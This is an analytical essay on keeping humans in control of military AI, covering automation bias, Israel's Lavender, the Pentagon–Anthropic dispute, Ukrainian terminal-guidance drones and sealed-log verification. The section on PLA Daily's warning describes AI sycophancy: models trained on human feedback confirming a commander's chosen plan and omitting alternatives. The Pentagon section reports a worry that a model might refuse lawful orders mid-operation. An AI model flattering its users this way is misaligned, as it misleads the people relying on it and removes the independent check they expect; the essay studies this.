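Professional experience doesn't guarantee that someone will catch an AI's mistakes. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests in health care and other fields in which AI help made people perform slightly better or far worse, depending on how well the AI performed. Experts often failed to recognise the AI's mistakes and recover from them.

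### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The most serious allegation that human review became a formality in a real war concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that scored residents of Gaza. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war they often acted as a "rubber stamp". One said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The officers said the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had marked someone. They also said commanders knew the system was right only about 90 per cent of the time. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their accounts.

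The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it added that analysts have orders to verify independently that each target is lawful. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, cited in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), call tools such as Lavender a "very preliminary" step and say that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that early reports of operators having only seconds were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had accepted.

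These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The army describes what it orders analysts to do, while +972's sources describe what some officers did, and armies don't always follow their own procedures under pressure. The sources may also have described just one stage of a longer process. Records showing who approved each strike, when, and on what evidence would help settle the matter, but the army is not known to have published any.

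If the sources are right, the check used evidence other than the score, but it could find only one kind of mistake. It would stop a strike on a woman carrying her husband's phone, but not one on a man who had bought his phone from a militant. If one in ten of the 37,000 people on the list was there by mistake, then 3,700 people were wrongly listed, and most of the men among them would have passed the check.

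If Kahn and colleagues are right, the fault lay in the commander's orders. A commander who accepts a score known to be wrong one time in ten, and tells officers to act on it, has set a policy. An officer who follows that policy may understand the machine's limits perfectly well and still have no influence on the outcome, so more training for her would change nothing.

### When the machine repeats the commander's view

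Even a commander who doesn't trust AI too much can lose the benefit of a second opinion if the AI just agrees with them. In June 2026, PLA Daily warned of "AI sycophancy", the tendency of AI models to fit their answers to what a user seems to want, even when the user is plainly wrong. Liu Zhen reported the warning in the South China Morning Post article *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. PLA Daily blamed how developers train models, including their use of human feedback. People tend to give better ratings to answers they agree with, so a model trained on those ratings learns to agree.

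The newspaper called this a "severe threat" to command, intelligence assessment and war games. It argued that a model might confirm a plan the commander had already chosen, distort the assessment to suit it and leave out the alternatives, but it gave no test results. Outside China, Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in The Hague, had described the same danger in a paper a year earlier. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025) summarises his paper and notes that the Dutch army was developing its own version of ChatGPT for wartime use.

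A model's agreement tells the commander less if the model tends to repeat her view. Suppose she and the model each judge correctly whether a truck is a launcher 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and when they do, they will be right 94 per cent of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). She may still feel 94 per cent sure when the model repeats her view, whether it does so always or only in half the cases. If it always does, they will always agree and be right 80 per cent of the time, as she would have been alone. If it repeats her view in half the cases and judges for itself in the other half, they will be right in 86 per cent of the cases where they agree.

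Flattery by a machine is a problem for the doctrine of human dominance, which relies on the person to guard against the machine's errors. When the machine flatters, the error starts with the person, and the machine fails to catch it because it defers to her. Requiring her to make the final decision does not help, because she already makes it.

### One hundred proposals, ten of them wrong

Suppose the republic's software proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and an officer reviews them all. If she approves every correct proposal, the result depends on how many of the wrong ones she catches.

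| Share of wrong proposals caught | Wrong proposals approved | Total approved | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 8 | 98 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5 | 95 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 2 | 92 | 2.2% |
| 90% | 1 | 91 | 1.1% |

In the first row of the table, the officer's review stops no wrong strikes, although she has formally made 100 decisions. Even an officer who catches 80 per cent of the wrong strikes approves two of them. At the same rates, a campaign with as many targets as the one against Iran would produce about seven wrong strikes a day.

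A high rejection rate proves little about human control. Suppose an officer reviews 100 proposed strikes, 10 of them wrong, and rejects 20 at random. On average, she will stop 2 wrong strikes and 18 correct ones. Of the 80 she approves, 8 will be wrong, which is still 10 per cent. Her judgement improves the list only if she rejects wrong proposals at a higher rate than correct ones.

The West Point results give a rough idea of how many errors might pass. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, so they would misjudge about 23 per cent of aircraft on their own, and wrong advice from the AI would confirm those mistakes. In about another 8 per cent of cases, they would change a right answer to match the AI's wrong one. The total is 31 per cent, or about 3 of the 10 wrong proposals. For the young civilians, who got 52 per cent right in practice, the same calculation gives between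 6 and 7. The estimate is crude because the practice rounds had no time limit. But in both groups, more errors would pass because people could not identify the aircraft than because they deferred to the AI, so an officer needs to be able to recognise a launcher even more than she needs to know the weaknesses of AI.

If better software gets only 1 proposal in 100 wrong, the officer may grow used to approving and catch just 20 per cent of errors. On average, 0.8 wrong strikes per 100 proposals would then get through, compared with two when the software made ten errors and she caught 80 per cent of them. The townspeople are safer, but the officer now stops one wrong strike in every 500 proposals, and it is fair to ask why she is needed. The usual answer is that she is there in case the software fails. Suppose the neighbour changes how it disguises its trucks and the number of wrong proposals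 goes back up to 10 in 100. If she still catches only 20 per cent, 8 wrong strikes per 100 proposals will get through until someone notices the change.

### Remedies for over-trust

**Training** has the longest record, with mixed results. After 2003 the US Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its Patriot courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that the courses did not get much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. In later tests, crews made the same kinds of mistake when events did not follow the script. The general who asked for the investigation described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that a system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for such a job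 would be.

The content of the training matters as well. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with none. That is a correlation, but it suggests a short introductory course could increase over-trust. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the army's Patriot with the navy's AEGIS and finds that doctrine, training and procedure can create or reduce automation bias, though mishaps remain possible. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the army's researchers recommended crews with more expertise and a redesign that gave operators effective control.

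The evidence for giving people extra time is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. The standby rule introduced after the Tornado shootdown was meant to provide a second look, but it failed within days because it left the automatic mode switched on. In the aircraft experiment, people who had AI advice changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds differed in both time and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result does not isolate the effect of haste. More time also doesn't help an officer who can see only the software's score.

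That makes independent evidence the more promising remedy. A 2025 review cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found that the most effective designs get users to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. For the truck behind the fish market, the officer could check a picture from a second drone that the software has not processed. She could also give her own view before she sees the score. Participants in the aircraft experiments always answered before seeing the advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so those experiments cannot show how much the order helps. A flattering model should instead answer first, before it has any sign of what the commander thinks.

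The same review found that **explanations** from the machine can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Requiring the officer to write down her own reasons fits better with the review's recommendations, though after 50 targets she may start copying the same sentence. PLA Daily's proposals against flattery, as relayed by Sputnik's Arabic service, combine several of these ideas. They call for AI systems used for sensitive tasks to display their basic assumptions, the evidence against their conclusion, the alternatives and the level of risk. They also call for different models to check one another and for people to review the results. However, models trained in similar ways may share faults, so agreement between two of them could be no more reliable than agreement between a model and its user.

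**Test errors** are wrong proposals that supervisors deliberately add to the queue and withdraw before anyone acts on them. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Neither the Patriot record nor the aircraft experiments show how much test errors would improve checking in a targeting cell. They would at least measure how many errors an officer catches, which cannot be learned from an approval log. If she catches 6 of 10 test errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, and estimating it to within ten points either way would take about 100 test errors.

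The most drastic remedy of 2003 came after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again in that campaign, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission, and that luckily no more came.

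## Whether armed forces do what their doctrines say

After the shootdowns of 2003, the US Army's Patriot units could not fire without the air force's permission, and it was easy to check whether they obeyed because a Patriot launch is highly visible. A promise that an officer will approve each missile is harder to check, since the missile flies the same way whether or not anyone studied the target. Outsiders have to infer whether the promise is kept from what an armed force buys, fields and orders its people to do, and from which records it lets others see.

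The available evidence differs by country. China advertises many of its smaller purchases but publishes few of its military orders. The United States publishes its main rule on autonomous weapons but discloses little about how it applies the rule, though a lawsuit made some of its files public in 2026. Ukraine and Russia film many of their drone attacks, but the footage seldom shows who or what chose the target.

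### What China buys and fields

For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves. The PLA asked for software to predict social unrest and political tension from news and social media, and for software to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most budgets were fairly small and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting more than buying finished equipment.

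The same researchers concluded in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, March 2026) that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, and that the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support software as an alternative to its weak, inexperienced officers. This would contradict the doctrine in PLA Daily, which says the commander should decide because his judgement is better than the machine's. Leaders who buy software to make up for poor commanders expect the machine's judgement to be better. A weak officer could still sign every order, but he would probably defer to the software, because in the aircraft experiments the people who did badly during practice were the most likely to switch to the AI's answer.

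The evidence for the purchases is much stronger than the evidence for the motive. A request for bids specifies what software must do, while the researchers explain the PLA's interest in it as distrust of officers. The procurement study's summary presents this explanation as the PLA's own view, but its conclusions call it something that *may* particularly interest the PLA. Wang and colleagues are even more cautious, listing the use of AI to offset commanders' shortcomings as a future possibility worth watching.

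The purchases are also compatible with the doctrine. Software that sorts intelligence for a commander fits the role PLA Daily describes for AI, and the United States, Israel and Ukraine have such systems too. Even the request about 80 aircraft does not specify whether a person would have to approve each attack. A request for a weapon with no approval step would be stronger evidence of a departure from the doctrine, but the study covers only public documents and found no requests for major weapons in them.

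China showed some of its newer weapons at a parade in September 2025, including uncrewed ground vehicles, undersea drones and autonomous jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft. A parade can't show who decides when a weapon fires, and the orders that would settle this are not public. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) noted that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, so outsiders have no Chinese counterpart to directive 3000.09 to compare the PLA's conduct with.

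Bresnick also studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 whose authors discussed obstacles to military AI. They worried about weak testing standards and about untrustworthy systems that might hit friendly forces or kill civilians. Without adequate testing, an armed force that intends to keep control can still lose it. If engineers have never tested a drone's recall signal under jamming, an officer with the authority to call off an attack may be unable to do so.

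### Purges and false reports

Lim tests the doctrine against the way Xi treats his commanders. On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who headed the department that plans operations. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. By August the commission's seven members had been reduced to Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts have permanent holders.

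PLA Daily still insists on the commander's final authority while Xi removes the commanders best able to use it. The removals do not violate the doctrine as written, because a temporary commander can approve a strike as validly as his predecessor. But the case for human command depends on commanders having the experience to see that a machine is wrong and the standing to say so. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may find it safer to follow the software, since he alone would be blamed if he overruled it and was wrong.

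Lim also argues that officers who fear a purge have reason to report what their leaders want to hear, and that software using their reports will repeat the falsehoods in figures that look precise. Suppose an operation needs at least eight of ten brigades to be ready. Each brigade has a 60 per cent chance of being ready, but its commander reports 90. If the brigades are independent of one another, software using the reports will put the chance that enough are ready at 93 per cent, when it is actually 17 per cent.

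The Chinese leadership knows about false reporting. In disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025, the commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". PLA Daily also discusses bad data at length, and Lim found about 340 articles that link AI to training data or data quality. But none of the articles Lim searched connects the data that military AI will use with the pressure to misreport that the purges create.

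False reporting affects only systems that depend on what people report, such as those that assess readiness, supplies or personnel. Software that searches satellite pictures for missile launchers does not use a brigade commander's reports. False reporting would therefore most harm the decisions to go to war and to set its aims, which every version of the doctrine reserves for people. A leader could make both decisions himself, with nobody questioning his authority, and still be wrong because his subordinates had entered false reports into the software he relied on.

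Neither study shows that the PLA has let machines take over from officers. Probasco and colleagues do not know whether the software the PLA requested worked or entered service. Other researchers cannot easily check the requests, because they are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually. Lim cannot show that false reports have corrupted a military AI system. The newspaper's silence about the purges may mean that officers have not noticed the danger, or only that no one is allowed to write about it. No one outside the leadership knows for certain why Xi removed the two generals, and Lim says only that Xi may be betting on AI to repair the damage.

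### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American evidence comes from a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to lift all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

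Anthropic's case against autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude was not yet dependable enough for this work, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company also said that dropping the two limits would contradict its founding values. Better models would weaken the first objection but not remove the second.

The department argued that commanders, not their suppliers, should decide how to use a lawful tool. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, later wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude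 Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the appeals court's opinion that this made him worry that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

Supporters of human control have reason to take the department's worry seriously. If an officer can't predict whether her software will carry out a lawful order, she does not fully control it, and soldiers could die if it refused during an operation. But a contract clause that both sides have read is a predictable limit. An officer who knows beforehand that she may not use Claude to run an autonomous weapon can plan to use something else.

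Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or to compel its services under the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining goods essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

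American law does not ban autonomous weapons, and directive 3000.09 permits them after a review, so "all lawful uses" includes them. Anthropic's clause would have been stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, though only for Anthropic's models. The dispute shows that the department would rather lose a supplier than promise in a contract that its AI will not select or strike targets by itself, although its officials say the AI does not do so now. It is not evidence that the department broke its doctrine, which permits such weapons, or that it plans to let Claude choose whom to kill.

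Michael has since described the disagreement more broadly. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In the California court's account, which relies largely on undisputed facts, there were only two uses the company would not allow. Michael may have had older or different terms in mind.

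### Two rulings on the same quarrel

The government had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. She noted that Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat, and that his department had kept negotiating with it afterwards.

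Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority held that the person's motive does not matter. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot keep using an old one for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a company that openly enforces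 its terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear it. Until the court rules otherwise, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The military had used them earlier in the year in the war against Iran, even after the talks collapsed.

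Both courts dealt with procurement and constitutional law, and neither ruled on whether a machine may choose human targets. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, according to Lin's order, and this matters more for human control than the outcome does. The company had no technical way to enforce the limits and could not directly see how the military used its model. The military's version recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic could not read them. If Hegseth had accepted the clause, the company would have had to take his department's word that it was complying.

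### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine gives both armies a practical reason to do without a person at the end of an attack. Jamming often breaks the radio link as a drone nears its target, and hills and trees can block the signal when the drone flies low. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and software steers the drone into it even if the link fails. Its use is well established, as manufacturers and soldiers have described and filmed it many times. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that terminal guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need one or two drones per hit instead of six or seven.

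With terminal guidance, a drone's pilot still proposes and approves the target vehicle, but she cannot call off the attack once the link is lost. The American directive would class such a drone as semi-autonomous. She loses control only for the last few hundred metres, which the drone covers in seconds, so the reasons for the attack have little time to change.

Evidence of drones that choose their own targets is much weaker. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that Scout drones had attacked Russian forces without human control on a small scale, but the claim came from their Ukrainian manufacturer, Saker. The claim that Russia's V2U drone chooses its own targets comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which reported in 2025 on the computer and camera it carries. Hardware from a wreck can show that a drone could recognise targets by itself, but not that it chose the target in a particular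 attack without a pilot. Ukraine also has an interest in drawing attention to foreign electronics in Russian weapons, though this does not make its account false.

In April 2026, Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a position using only robots and drones. People may have steered every one of them from a bunker, so the capture does not show that machines chose their own targets.

Ukraine and Russia have both been open about their interest in giving weapons more autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in early 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. Russia has opposed binding rules at the UN, so it has made fewer commitments that it could break. The difficulty of the task may have slowed both armies more than any doctrine has. According to the Foreign Affairs essay on China,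 building an autonomous drone is much easier than using it well on a contested battlefield, where it may attack drones from its own side.

### Checking that a person approved

Arms inspectors can count missiles and measure warheads, but a human approval step is harder to verify because it consists of a few lines of software and an order to use them. A Patriot battery looks the same from outside in automatic and semi-automatic mode. Software is also easy to change. The appeals court remarked that the Pentagon cannot keep an old version of Claude forever, and the same is true of weapons software, so an inspector who approves this month's program learns little about next month's.

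A drone without a radio receiver cannot take a recall order, and an engineer who opens one up can see whether a receiver is there. Inspectors could therefore partly test China's demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, for example by asking a crew to launch a drone, jam it lightly and call it back. It is harder to check who chose the target, because that choice leaves no such physical trace.

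| Method | What it could establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a weapon or wreck apart | Whether anyone could have called the weapon off | Whether anyone was listening, and who chose the target |
| Watching a demonstration | That this version waits for approval | Later software, or a different mode in wartime |
| Giving officers test errors | How many wrong proposals they catch | How they behave when tired or under fire |
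| Inspecting sealed logs | Who approved an attack, when, and what was on the screen | Whether the officer thought about it |

Sealed logs are the most developed proposal for a treaty. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann described it in a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour limits on military robots. For every attack, the armed force would store the sensor pictures and what the operator saw and did. A computer would turn this record into a short code, called a hash, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The force would keep the record secret and give only the code to an international body. If an attack later aroused suspicion, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against the code.

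The method would let a state protect its secrets in most cases, but would make it risky to invent an approval after an attack. Suppose the republic's navy carries out 1,000 attacks and nobody approved 50 of them. Inspectors who examined 60 records chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. They could also see from the times in the log if an officer had approved a target every few seconds.

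But the hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since its creation. A navy could program its drones to log a false approval at the moment of the attack, or to leave some attacks out. Inspectors could look for missing attacks by comparing the number of hashes with the number of strikes that satellites and journalists recorded. To detect false approvals, they would have to examine the drones' software, which few armed forces would let a foreigner do.

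A country's own inspectors, such as a military auditor or a parliamentary committee with security clearance, could read complete logs, including records like the risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and question the officers named in them. Foreign governments would still have to trust those inspectors. Armed forces have their own reason to keep accurate logs, because a general who wants to know why a drone hit a lorry needs the same record as an inspector.
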